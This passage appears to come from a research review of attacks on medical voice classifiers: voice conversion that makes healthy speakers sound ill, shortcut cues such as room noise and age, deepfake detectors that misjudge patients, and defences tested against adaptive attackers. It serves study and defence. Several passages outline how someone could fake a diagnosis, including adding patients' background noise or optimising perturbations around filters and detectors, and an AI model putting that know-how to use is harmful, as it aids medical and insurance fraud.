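With s = 16,000 and α = 0.8, for example, a resonance at 500 hertz moves up to about 692 hertz, and one at 3,500 hertz moves down to about 3,284 hertz. The speaker seems to have a differently shaped mouth and throat. Since the original buzz remains, much of the jitter and shimmer should survive. This is useful to a doctor, but an attacker can't use the method to add jitter or shimmer.

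Ling-GAN is the converter described in the five steps above. From a pool of 5,000 artificial voices, it takes the first that differs enough from the original, as measured by cosine distance. It was not trained on pathological speech. Ling-Pros-GAN describes the voice differently and creates new candidates each time it runs. Zhu also trained its voice generator further on recordings from three COVID-19 collections, to make its artificial voices more like those of infected speakers.

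Zhu points out that the same technique could work in reverse. Given a description of a particular person's voice, a converter could change that person's apparent state of health, for example from healthy to ill. Zhu calls such recordings pathological deepfakes but doesn't measure how often a healthy speaker's converted recording gets a COVID-19 diagnosis. The deepfakes in the experiments are anonymised versions of recordings from the existing collections, meant to preserve each speaker's apparent state of health. Zhu tested whether detectors of artificial speech recognised them.

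Zhu, Davoust and Falk presented the conference paper DeepSick in 2025. Any success rate it reports for making healthy voices sound ill would be evidence that the signs of disease had been imitated only if processing and recording conditions were ruled out as the cause.

It is also uncertain whether Ling-Pros-GAN learned anything specific to COVID-19. Zhu describes the extra training data as the combined training sets of the three collections, and such collections contain healthy speakers as well as infected ones. Zhu's plots show that the generator's artificial voices became more like the voices in those collections, but the similarity could come from the microphones people used at home or the languages they spoke. To learn the difference between ill and healthy speakers, the generator would need to receive the two groups separately, as CycleGAN does, or have a label for each recording.

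Framing a particular person is also difficult because the altered recording must still sound like that person. Zhu found that the embeddings that identify a speaker also carried most of the information about COVID-19. A simple classifier using only these embeddings reached an area under the curve of 0.739, 0.697 and 0.571 on the three collections, better than classifiers using only pitch or only phonemes and pauses. If identity and illness are this mixed, swapping in a patient's embedding transfers the patient's identity along with the signs of illness. Software for checking identity almost never recognised the original speakers after either neural conversion, but it still recognised nearly half after the McAdams method.

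This matters less to speakers who fake their own illness, since the office that receives the file may never have heard their voices. They could also make many attempts, because Ling-Pros-GAN produces a different voice each time it processes the same recording. At 23.62 seconds per attempt, it would produce about 150 versions in an hour.

### What conversion did to COVID-19 classifiers

Zhu tested the converters on five COVID-19 classifiers. Four used support vector machines on large sets of computed features, and the fifth was a neural network that took mel-spectrograms as input. The recordings came from the multilingual CSS collection and the English-language DiCOVA2 and Cambridge collections.

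In the first test, the classifiers had learned from ordinary recordings and then had to judge converted ones. This is the situation an attacker would face. The table gives the average drop in the area under the curve, relative to its value on unconverted recordings:

| Collection | McAdams | Ling-GAN | Ling-Pros-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | 8.9% | 27.3% | 25.2% |
| DiCOVA2 | 5.9% | 30.5% | 20.4% |
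| Cambridge | 6.3% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Average | 7.0% | 22.5% | 18.1% |

A 22.5% drop would take a classifier from 0.75 to about 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The drops on the Cambridge collection look small, but the classifiers may already have been scoring close to 0.5 there. Elsewhere in the thesis, two benchmark classifiers trained and tested on that collection reach only 0.541 and 0.543.

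Ling-Pros-GAN did less damage than Ling-GAN, which Zhu attributes to the fact that it keeps the pitch and rhythm and produces more COVID-like voices. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because the converters differ in both respects. The pitch and rhythm probably contributed little on their own, since Zhu's simple classifier scored only between 0.520 and 0.564 using only features such as pitch. Testing a version of Ling-Pros-GAN without the extra training would settle the question.

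The area under the curve doesn't depend on a threshold, so these figures can't be used to calculate how many healthy speakers would receive a false diagnosis. To measure the false positives caused by conversion, Zhu would have to set a threshold using ordinary recordings, convert only the recordings of healthy speakers that the classifier had labelled correctly, and count how many labels changed. This would be a small addition to the experiment because the thesis already describes everything needed.

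### Did the classifier hear a disease or the software?

Zhu also trained the classifiers on converted recordings. They did almost as well as on ordinary speech when the same converter had processed both the training and the test recordings, but nearly all of them did no better than guessing when the two sets had gone through different converters.

Zhu takes the second result as a sign that anonymisation may remove much of the information about COVID-19. The first result counts against this, because training on converted speech could not have restored information that conversion had erased. A better explanation is that each converter alters the sound in its own way, and a classifier that wasn't trained on those alterations can no longer detect the patterns it learned. Plots in the thesis support this for the computed features, where recordings from different converters form separate clusters.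 For mel-spectrograms the clusters overlap, and Zhu suggests that classifiers using them are therefore less sensitive to conversion. That held for CSS, but on DiCOVA2 the mel-spectrogram classifier had the largest drop of the three types compared, 34.0%, when the converters didn't match.

A voice converter that was not designed to imitate COVID-19 can still change a classifier's scores substantially. An attacker who converts healthy voices and sees the labels flip therefore can't conclude that he has copied the disease. The vocoder alone may have flipped them, so its effect needs a separate control.

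The classifiers recovered after retraining even though Ling-GAN replaces the voice and the pitch, leaving little more than the phonemes and pauses to indicate whether the speaker had COVID-19. Zhu found that infected speakers mispronounced more and paused less, although one might expect people with a respiratory infection to pause more to catch their breath. Part of the pattern could come from the speech recognition program, which is built for English and could count noise or a foreign language as mispronunciation. If so, some of the information that survived conversion would reflect the recording rather than the speaker's health.

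Voice conversion could also transfer recording conditions from a patient to a healthy speaker. Zhu suspects that infected people in DiCOVA2 recorded themselves while isolating indoors, so their recordings contain more echo. A converter that learned the infected speakers' style might learn the echo too. If the classifier associates echo with infection, it would label the converted recording as infected, while a listener would hear a healthy person in a room with an echo. Conversion can also make a classifier more dependent on recording quality. One classifier performed about as well overall after the McAdams method, but its performance gap between clean and noisy recordings grew to more than 10%.

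Researchers could separate these possibilities by converting each healthy speaker twice, once with the style of a patient and once with the style of another healthy person. The same software produces both versions, so it should leave similar artifacts in each. The patients and healthy people whose styles are used must also have been recorded with the same equipment in the same kind of room, to rule out differences in the recording.

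Take again 80 healthy speakers whom a classifier labels correctly. Suppose that patients' styles flip 60 of the labels and healthy donors' styles flip 44. The attack success rate is 75%, but the disease accounts for only 20 percentage points of it, and processing and the change of speaker account for the other 55. Because each speaker appears in both conditions, the comparison depends on the speakers whose labels differ between them:

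| | Flipped with a healthy donor | Not flipped with a healthy donor |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped with a patient | 40 | 20 |
| Not flipped with a patient | 4 | 16 |

If the patients' styles had no effect of their own, the 24 speakers with differing labels should split roughly evenly. A split of 20 to 4 or more uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance with a probability of about 0.0015, so it would be good evidence that the styles had an effect.

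The calculation treats the speakers as independent, which is reasonable only if the donor patients vary too. If researchers convert all 80 speakers with one patient's style, the result mostly reflects that patient. An unusual accent or a bad microphone in that patient's recordings could produce the whole difference.

A second test would vary how ill the voice sounds. If h is the embedding of a healthy donor and d that of a patient recorded in the same conditions, a converter can use anything in between:

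e = (1 − λ) · h + λ · d, with λ from 0 to 1

The converter leaves similar artifacts at every setting of λ. If the classifier's score jumps when a recording is converted at λ = 0 and then stays level as λ increases, those artifacts probably caused the jump. If the score rises steadily with λ, and clinicians who don't know the setting also hear a more severe disorder, the converter is probably copying symptoms.

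Researchers could also run the conversion backwards and give patients' recordings the vocal style of healthy donors. A converter that changes the signs of disease should then lower the patients' scores. If scores rise in both directions, the classifier is probably reacting to the processing itself. Existing converters that make dysphonic voices sound healthier would be a convenient starting point.

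*Towards Inclusive ASR* comes closest to showing that voice conversion can transfer the signs of a disorder. Conversion raised the share of healthy recordings labelled dysarthric, while changes of speed and tempo had hardly any effect. Those changes serve as a partial control because they show that not every kind of processing flips the label. A vocoder's buzz should also affect the rhythm and melody that those classifiers measured less than it affects measures of voice quality. But speeding up a recording leaves different marks from rebuilding it with a neural network, so the study still needs a comparison with conversion that uses healthy donors. A classifier that measures only rhythm and melody is also easier to fool than a listener, who would notice if a supposedly slurred speaker pronounced every consonant clearly.

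## What the classifiers rely on instead of disease

If researchers record all their patients in one room and all their healthy volunteers in another, a voice classifier can score well by recognising the room. It may then report disease in any healthy person recorded in a room that sounds like the patients' room. The sound of the room is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not a sign of the disease. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

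### Two rooms

*Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection* tested this with PC-GITA, the Spanish recordings that Amiri and Kodrasi attacked. PC-GITA suits the test because all its speakers sat in one sound-proof booth at a clinic in Medellín, according to *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech* (2024). The researchers added one background noise, such as a kitchen, to the healthy speakers' recordings and another, such as a living room, to the patients'. The speech had 100 times the energy of the noise.

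The convolutional network labelled 99.9% of new speakers correctly when their recordings had the same noises as the training recordings, but only 54.1% when the recordings were clean, barely better than guessing. The accuracy of the classifier built on wav2vec 2.0 fell from 98.1% to 70.3%. Nobody tested healthy speakers' recordings with the patients' noise added, but the convolutional network relied so heavily on the noise that it would probably have labelled most of those speakers diseased.

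In one version of the experiment, the healthy speakers' noise was also 20 decibels louder than the patients', and the network's accuracy on clean recordings was 51.3%. It would have scored 50% by labelling every clean recording diseased, which is plausible because the patients' recordings had been quieter. If so, a healthy person could get a false diagnosis by recording in a quiet room.

Real collections have similar problems. In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) cite their group's earlier finding that classifiers trained on TORGO and UA-Speech, two collections of dysarthric speech, do considerably better on the parts of the recordings without speech than on the speech itself.

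Removing the noise with software may not help. In a new experiment, Amiri and colleagues added a different background noise to each of four emotions, then cleaned the recordings with a noise-removal program before training. At the louder noise level, the classifier recognised up to 85.4% of emotions in the cleaned recordings, compared with 59.3% for a classifier trained and tested on clean speech. The program had apparently left traces that revealed which noise it had removed, much as a vocoder can leave traces in a converted voice.

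### What the pauses reveal

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for shortcuts in five widely used collections of recordings. They trained the same kind of classifier on whole recordings, on only the first second of each, and on only the parts where a speech detector found no speech. A classifier that depends on how people speak should do much worse without the speech.

The table gives their weighted F1 scores for embeddings from wav2vec 2.0. This measure accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

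| Collection | Task | Speakers | First second | Pauses only | Whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so the classifier's task was to identify where each recording came from. It scored 0.89 using only the pauses. This shows that the recording site audibly affects the recordings, but not that any medical classifier uses this effect.

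The evidence from the four medical tasks is mixed. The pauses were as informative as the whole recording on TORGO and DAIC-WOZ, but less informative on the two Parkinson's collections, and useless on one of those, MDVR-KCL.

Some of the scores are also less impressive than they look. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 people are not depressed, so a program that called nobody depressed would score about 0.66. Classifiers also scored the same on the first second as on the whole recording with all three sets of features, which is odd for such different inputs and worth checking. The TORGO test used a fifth of the speakers, which is only three people. The MDVR-KCL test had about seven speakers, and removing noise raised the score for pauses from 0.52 to 0.87 with another set of features, so chance probably plays a large part.

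Pauses can also contain signs of disease. A speech detector may label weak or slurred speech as silence, and it would label laboured breathing the same way. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they have not identified the cues the classifiers use or shown that confounds account for all of the performance.

The Pitt corpus, a collection of interviews for research on Alzheimer's disease, is a more convincing case. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) describes a classifier trained on the interviewees' speech and then given only the interviewer's. It still detected Alzheimer's disease in the interviewee with 83.1% accuracy. Interviewers may speak differently to someone with dementia, but the silent parts of the recordings were also enough to detect the disease, which suggests that classifiers rely on the recording conditions.

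### Recognising the speaker

A classifier can also score well by recognizing the voices of people who appear in both the training and the test data, a problem known as speaker leakage.

Leakage is hard to measure because adding a test speaker's recordings to the training data normally also makes the training data larger. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, kept the size constant. They cut the interviews of 189 people from DAIC-WOZ into 6,545 segments and set aside 38 people, who had 1,428 segments. Half of each person's segments went into the test set, 714 in all. The researchers then built two training sets of 5,117 segments:

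- The first contained only segments from the other 151 people.
- The second contained 4,403 of those segments plus the remaining 714 from the 38 test speakers.

A wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned to detect depression was 58.74% accurate after training on the first set and 97.65% accurate after training on the second, which differed in only 14% of its segments. When tested on identifying the 38 speakers, the second model named the right one 90.95% of the time, compared with 2.63% by guessing.

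But each participant gave only one interview, so both halves of a person's segments share a microphone, a room and a mood. We can't tell from the experiment whether the classifier recognised the voice or the recording. Having trained on a patient could help the classifier less if that patient returns months later. The low figure is also imprecise. If a classifier labelled 22 of 38 people correctly, the 95% Wilson interval would be 42% to 72%.

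Leakage of speakers between training and test data could seriously mislead anyone who attacks a depression classifier. If the classifier does no better than guessing on new speakers, the healthy speakers it labels correctly are mostly correct by chance. Any processing that randomly reshuffles its labels would flip about half of them, producing an attack success rate of about 50% without adding anything that resembles depression. Leakage doesn't explain the attack on the Parkinson's classifiers, because Amiri and Kodrasi kept training and test speakers apart.

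### Recognising old age

Parkinson's disease mostly affects older people, and voices change with age. In *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a classifier's performance comes from age alone. They used Bridge2AI-Voice, a public collection from five clinical sites in the United States and Canada. The 106 people with Parkinson's disease were 72.3 years old on average, and the 147 healthy controls were 44.8.

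The researchers trained a network with 86.4 million parameters on spectrograms of the speech, and a simple formula on each person's age alone. The table compares the two by the area under the curve, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| People compared | Number | Speech | Age alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a known age | 252 | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| Ages 60 to 80 | 129 | 0.787 | 0.568 |
| Ages 60 to 80, network retrained on this group | 129 | 0.798 | 0.555 |
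| Ages 60 to 80, United States, pairs matched by age and sex | 56 | 0.760 | 0.504 |
| Ages 60 to 80, United States | 84 | 0.726 | Not reported |

In the full group, the network did not perform significantly better than the formula, which used no audio. Among people of similar age, the formula performed close to chance, but the network still separated patients from healthy speakers, so it had learned something besides age.

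Geography could explain part of that. All 62 Canadians in the comparison had Parkinson's disease, so anything distinctive about Canadian recordings would have predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Purkayastha and colleagues consider the American figure of 0.726 the least confounded. With 39 patients and 45 controls, its 95% interval is roughly 0.62 to 0.84 by a standard approximation. The true value may be slightly lower, because the researchers decided when to stop training by checking results on the same people they later used as the test group.

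The network also performed worse on spectrograms that had been computed differently. The area under the curve fell to 0.618 on an earlier release of the collection, which contains spectrograms of many of the same people but with 201 frequency bands instead of 60. Purkayastha and colleagues attribute the drop to the processing, but the comparison group had changed too. It contained 381 people without Parkinson's disease, far more than the 147 healthy controls, so many of them presumably had other conditions that affect the voice.

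Few researchers check whether their classifiers rely on age instead of disease. Purkayastha and colleagues surveyed 13 published studies of voice and Parkinson's disease. Seven reported the ages of both the people with Parkinson's and those without it, and none tested how well age alone would distinguish the two groups.

### What shortcuts mean for attacks

A shortcut gives an attacker an easier target than the disease. Imitating the irregular vibration of a diseased vocal fold is difficult even for good software, but adding room noise is easy. *Suppressing Noise Disparity* proposes nearly the same operation as a remedy. During training, its method takes noise from the pauses in one group's recordings and adds it to the other group's, so that noise no longer predicts the label. An attacker could instead add patients' noise only to a healthy speaker's recording, after training, without knowing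 the classifier's parameters or imitating any symptoms.

Age could work in a similar way. According to Purkayastha and colleagues, pitch falls with age, jitter and shimmer rise, and the harmonics-to-noise ratio drops. A classifier that has partly learned to detect old age might therefore report Parkinson's disease if someone altered a recording of a forty-year-old to sound seventy. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

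The attacker still has to find a shortcut that makes the classifier more likely to report the disease. If the classifier was trained on a public research collection, the attacker can look for one by comparing the patients' recordings with the healthy speakers'. A company's training data would normally be secret. A healthy speaker's recording may also already contain whatever the classifier associates with illness, in which case the classifier would report a disease without any attack.

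Shortcuts also make attack studies less informative. If a classifier relies on differences between rooms, an attack that flips its labels shows how easily someone can disguise a room, but shows almost nothing about a classifier that measures tremor or hoarseness. The Cagliari group's tones, for instance, could have imitated some difference between the two sets of recordings. The silence test is awkward to apply to those recordings because a held vowel has no pauses, so researchers would have to use the moments before and after the vowel, if the recordings still contain them.

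### Would better data remove the weakness?

Amiri and Kodrasi suggest three possible reasons why voice classifiers are fragile: they rely on irrelevant high-frequency features, their datasets are small, and some of the labels are wrong.

But gradient attacks also work on programs trained on far more data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, describes a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs. The network labelled 94.1% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.7% after an attack that changed each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels. In speech recognition, which is closer to the medical case, *Deep Representation Learning in Speech Processing* (2020) recounts that Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time against DeepSpeech. DeepSpeech was then one of the best transcription programs, so an attack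 can succeed even against a program that has clearly learned to recognise words.

The voice experiments also suggest that room noise is not the main cause. Amiri and Kodrasi's speakers all sat in the same booth. When they retrained their network with background noise, they added the same kind of noise to both groups at the same level, 45 decibels above the perturbation. This noise would have masked most faint differences between the original recordings, yet the network still labeled almost no speaker correctly under attack. The network could still have used other shortcuts, such as an age difference.

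One influential theory makes the two explanations harder to separate. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks exploit patterns that do predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. *Natural Jammers* (2026) notes that many researchers came to regard these patterns as "spurious shortcuts". But a faint pattern caused by Parkinson's disease, unlike the hum of one clinic's ventilator, would still predict the disease in another hospital.

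Crawford and colleagues repeated the theory's most striking experiment. They altered each photograph so that a network classified it as a randomly chosen class, for example a dog as a cat, and labelled it with that class. They then trained a new network only on these altered photographs. It classified 62.0% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% by guessing, so the alterations must have contained real information about the chosen classes.

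Some attacks instead exploit blind spots of a single network rather than patterns in the data. Crawford and colleagues call these perturbations adversarial bugs. They made perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way from different random starting points, and a new network trained on these scored only 11.3%. Bugs were common in weak attacks and rare in strong ones. By one of the researchers' cut-offs, bugs made up 39.6% of successful attacks at a limit of 3 levels and 0.2% at 8.

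If the attacks on voice classifiers mostly exploit bugs, cleaner recordings won't help much. If they exploit room noise or age, cleaner recordings should.

### How to separate the causes

The most direct test would be to train two classifiers that differ only in whether they can use a shortcut. PC-GITA would be suitable because its original recordings are fairly clean. For the first classifier, researchers would add kitchen noise to all the healthy speakers' recordings and living-room noise to all the patients' recordings. For the second, they would add each noise to half of the recordings in each group. The speakers, the amount of data and the network would stay the same.

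They would then attack recordings of new healthy speakers with kitchen noise in the background, which both classifiers encountered in training, and count only recordings that both had labelled correctly before the attack. For each recording, they would look for the quietest perturbation that produces a "diseased" label. If the shortcut causes the weakness, the second classifier should withstand much louder perturbations than the first. If perturbations 60 decibels below the speech fool both classifiers, the noise shortcut can't be the main cause.

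Amiri and Kodrasi have in effect already done half of this, since their noise-trained network had no noise shortcut to use and still failed. The other half is to run the same attack on a network with a shortcut. The network with the shortcut might even be harder to fool. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time because of the noise may give healthy speakers scores far from the threshold, while one that depends on faint signs of Parkinson's disease may give many of them scores near it. Researchers should therefore also publish the scores from before the attack.

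A second experiment could show what the perturbations contain. Researchers would give each training recording a random label, "healthy" or "diseased", and add a perturbation that pushes the original classifier towards that label. They would train a new classifier on the results and test it on unaltered recordings of other speakers, first from the same collection and then from another hospital:

| Same collection | Another hospital | Likely explanation |
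|---|---|---|
| Better than guessing | Better than guessing | Faint but real signs of disease |
| Better than guessing | No better than guessing | A shortcut |
| No better than guessing | No better than guessing | Bugs in the original network |

The second hospital would need patients and healthy speakers of similar age, all recorded in the same way, or the same shortcut might work there too. The original classifier would also have to work at that hospital, because otherwise a failure there would not be evidence about the perturbations. With only 100 speakers, the result in the last row could be due to too little training data. Bridge2AI-Voice is larger, but the release that Purkayastha and colleagues used provides spectrograms rather than sound files, so an attack on it would alter a spectrogram, and the altered spectrogram might not correspond to any recording that someone could submit.

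## Detecting altered recordings and making classifiers harder to mislead

Better training data would remove only some of a voice classifier's weaknesses, so its operators also need defences. They can check each recording before classifying it, make the classifier harder to mislead, or control how people record themselves and what happens after a doubtful result. The last approach looks the most promising, although nobody appears to have tested it on voice classifiers. Programs that detect fake speech miss many kinds of alteration and may reject genuine patients.

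### Detecting copies of patients' voices

Many programs that generate speech use a neural codec, a pair of networks that compresses sound into a sequence of codes and then rebuilds it, leaving faint traces. *HCFD* introduces Healthcare CodecFake, a dataset for testing whether detectors can find these traces in patients' speech.

The researchers took English and Chinese recordings from existing collections on depression, Alzheimer's disease and dysarthria. The English recordings came from DAIC-WOZ, the Pitt corpus and TORGO. For each genuine clip, they made one fake with each of seven codecs. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data.

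They then tested several detectors, including AASIST, a widely used network for recognising fake speech. The table gives the share of clips that the detectors labelled correctly as genuine or fake:

| Detector | Language | Depression | Alzheimer's disease | Dysarthria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, trained on ordinary speech | English | 48.6% | 34.2% | 36.7% |
| AASIST, trained on ordinary speech | Chinese | 45.8% | 30.8% | 34.0% |
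| AASIST, retrained on these collections | English | 60.8% | 52.1% | 56.1% |
| AASIST, retrained on these collections | Chinese | 58.1% | 48.5% | 54.8% |
| Best new detector | English | 97.0% | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| Best new detector | Chinese | 94.4% | 94.4% | 93.2% |

If the test sets kept the ratio of seven fakes to one genuine clip, a program that labeled every clip fake would be 87.5% accurate. At that ratio, AASIST would have missed most of the fakes. Retraining helped only a little, so the lack of training on patients' speech was just part of the problem.

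The best detector summarizes several parts of a recording separately, because codec traces may appear in only some of them. With a single summary, its accuracy on the English Alzheimer's recordings fell to 55.0%. The full detector was about 95% accurate on all three English tasks when tested on codecs it had not encountered in training.

The researchers also report that the detector's equal error rate was between 5.2% and 6.8%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the detector wrongly flags the same proportion of genuine clips as the proportion of fakes it misses. The calculation includes all the genuine clips, including those from healthy participants, so the rate for patients alone could be higher or lower.

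Healthcare CodecFake doesn't test induced false positives, because none of its fakes makes a healthy speaker sound ill. Each fake is a rebuilt copy of a genuine clip, with the same words, the same speaker and most of the same signs of disease. If a voice classifier labels the copy of a depressed person's recording "depressed", the label is still correct. The collection also leaves out voice conversion, text-to-speech, replayed recordings and calculated perturbations. A detector that looks for codec traces can't be expected to flag an added hum or a lowered pitch.

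A detector that looks for traces of neural codecs might also flag unaltered recordings. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, expects that neural codecs may replace older compression methods in internet calls. If they do, an unaltered recording of a patient's video appointment would contain the same traces as a fake.

A more relevant benchmark would include healthy speakers' original recordings, copies altered to make those speakers sound ill, and recordings of genuine patients made in the same way as the originals. Researchers could then report how many altered recordings a detector catches and how many patients it wrongly flags.

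### Can listeners tell?

People are not a reliable safeguard either. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. They did worse than chance on fully synthetic recordings, although they rated the quality of those recordings differently from that of real speech.

Hoarseness can make it harder to tell real voices from artificial ones. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Synthetic Voice Detection with Dysphonic Speakers* (Romero, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025), 26 native Spanish speakers listened to 80 clips and judged whether each voice was natural or artificial. Half the clips were real voices, and half were clones of the same people made with commercial software from ElevenLabs. The real voices in each language, Spanish and English, came from ten people without a diagnosed voice disorder, five with mild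 to moderate dysphonia and five with severe dysphonia.

Listeners correctly judged 75% of the real Spanish voices with mild to moderate dysphonia to be natural, compared with 62% of those without a disorder. But they also accepted more of the clones with mild to moderate dysphonia, so they were more inclined to believe a slightly hoarse voice, not better at spotting fakes. With severe Spanish voices and all the English ones, they did about as well as guessing.

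Romero and colleagues suggest that mild hoarseness is familiar from everyday life, while severe dysphonia is rare enough to sound strange. If so, someone faking an illness would do best to fake a mild one. However, the statistical test treated every answer as independent, although all the answers for a severity group in one language concerned the same five people and their clones. The listeners also had no clinical training and always heard the Spanish voices first, so they may have been tired by the time they heard the English ones.

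The clones copied the voices of people who were already hoarse, so the study doesn't show whether listeners would believe a healthy voice that software had made hoarse.

Clinical training may not be enough to tell synthetic recordings from real ones. When Moëll and Sand Aronsson played their cloned dysarthric speech to a speech-language pathologist, the pathologist judged 30% of the synthetic samples to be real and heard dysarthria in all of them. The test had only one listener, and these clones, too, copied people who already had the disorder. Still, the result shows that a doctor who hears illness in a voice has not confirmed that the recording is genuine.

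### When a genuine patient sounds fake

A detector can also reject a real patient's recording, because illness makes speech unusual. *FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) tested six detectors on 21,855 genuine clips of stuttered speech, using thresholds set beforehand on a standard benchmark of fluent speech. At those thresholds, the detectors wrongly flagged 8% of the benchmark's genuine clips as synthetic, compared with an average of 87% of the stuttered clips.

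Other thresholds gave averages of 82% and 71%. Even when Yadav and colleagues chose new thresholds to suit the stuttered speech, the average equal error rate was 36.3%, compared with 5.3% on the benchmark.

Stuttering may not explain all of this, though the cause makes little difference to a patient whose recording a clinic rejects. The stuttered clips came from podcasts, which sound different from the benchmark's recordings. One of the six detectors also flagged nearly every genuine recording of fluent volunteers in Mozilla's Common Voice collection, so it was reacting to something other than a speech disorder. A fair comparison would need fluent speakers from the same podcasts.

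The detectors are also a few years old, and Yadav and colleagues did not test them on people with Parkinson's disease or depression. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) presents a detector that relies on the melody and rhythm of speech, and warns that it could classify the speech of people with monotone voices or speech disorders as machine-generated. Monotone speech is typical of Parkinson's disease and common in depression.

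Deepfake detectors sometimes rely on cues that might also appear in patients' genuine recordings. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) found that one detector treats unusually clean silence as a sign of fakery, while another relies on abrupt starts and ends of words. A phone's noise suppression could produce the clean silence, and dysarthria might produce the abrupt starts and ends. All three detectors in the study misclassified heavily compressed recordings.

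In *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection*, Staněk, Frič and colleagues (2026) tested a detector based on 36 measures of breathing, voice and timing, including jitter, shimmer and pauses. Disease changes largely the same measures. The detector's lowest equal error rate was 21.4%, and its lowest on a dataset left out of training was 32.8%.

It is hard to predict how this detector would classify a hoarse patient's voice, because in one version a higher value on one measure of jitter counted towards "fake" and on another towards "genuine". Staněk and colleagues did not test patients. They also used only recordings longer than 14 seconds, so their method would not suit a two-second "ah".

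A speaker's age could make detectors flag genuine recordings or miss fakes. In Yadav and colleagues' tests, most detectors wrongly flagged genuine speech more often for people in their teens or sixties than for other age groups. *SCDF* (2025) found that detectors were less likely to catch fakes of older speakers. Many people with Parkinson's disease or dementia are older still.

King points out that every detector will label some genuine speech fake. If fakes are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 recordings, 10 of them altered, and uses a detector that misclassifies 6% of altered recordings and 6% of genuine ones, which is about as good as the best result on Healthcare CodecFake. The detector would catch about nine of the altered recordings but also flag about 600 genuine ones, so more than 98% of the recordings it flags would be genuine.

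### Protecting the classifier

Input filtering removes parts of a recording that an attacker might exploit. Amiri and Kodrasi's perturbations had most of their energy at high frequencies, so a natural first step is to remove everything above, say, 4,000 hertz, though nobody appears to have published a test of this on an attacked voice classifier. The filter would also remove some of the hiss of a breathy voice, which can be a sign of disease. Filtering is even less suited to the Cagliari group's tones, because a tone between 100 and 150 hertz falls within the pitch range of many men's voices.

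An ensemble combines several classifiers, so an attacker has to mislead most of them. This should help most against perturbations that exploit weaknesses specific to one network. It should help less against changes that affect every classifier. When Perelli and colleagues lowered the pitch, all six of their classifiers labelled fewer healthy samples correctly.

No one seems to have published an attack on an ensemble of voice classifiers. Ensembles have done best in recent competitions for detecting fake speech, according to King. But *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* reports only a modest gain from combining three detectors, probably because compression misled all of them.

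A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. One way to get it is randomised smoothing. The program makes many copies of the recording, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies labelled "healthy", the label is safe from any perturbation δ with

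√Σδₙ² < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The program can't test every possible noisy copy, so in practice it uses a cautious estimate of p.

The guarantee works because a small perturbation barely changes the range of noisy recordings that the classifier receives. For example, two seconds of speech at 16,000 measurements per second contains 32,000 numbers. If σ is 0.01 and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "healthy", the limit is 0.01 × 2.33 = 0.0233. Spread over the 32,000 numbers, this allows a root-mean-square change of about 0.00013, which is 52 decibels below speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05. The guarantee would therefore cover perturbations 60 decibels below the speech, the level at which Amiri and Kodrasi's attack succeeded.

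In a 55-second recording, the same total is spread over 880,000 numbers, so the guarantee covers only perturbations at least 66 decibels below the speech, which is not enough.

The harder condition to meet is that 99% of the noisy copies receive the same label. Noise with σ = 0.01 is only 14 decibels below the speech, and a classifier that depends on faint signs of disease may label the copies differently. The guarantee also does not ensure that the original label was correct. It does not protect against cruder attacks either, because a two-second tone with an amplitude of 0.2 exceeds the limit more than a thousandfold. No published study appears to have calculated a certified bound for a voice classifier.

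Adversarial training has at least been tried on one. It left Amiri and Kodrasi's network with very low accuracy under attack.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can look good simply because the attacker in the experiment ignored it. Suppose researchers calculate perturbations for an unprotected classifier, then add a filter and find that most of the attacks fail. An attacker who knows about the filter would include it in the calculation:

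maximise L(f(g(x + δ)), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here g is the filter, and the other symbols are as before. If g removes high frequencies, the gradient at those frequencies is zero, so the attacker puts the perturbation at lower frequencies. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Schwarzer and colleagues did something similar when they included a room's acoustics in their calculations.

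If a detector d estimates the probability that a recording is fake, the attacker can try to get past both programs at once:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · d(x + δ)

The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. To avoid it, he may have to accept a louder perturbation or a lower success rate, and a useful defence makes the perturbation much louder or the success rate much lower. Researchers should therefore report the attack success rate twice, once for an attacker unaware of the defence and once for an attacker who has designed his attack around it.

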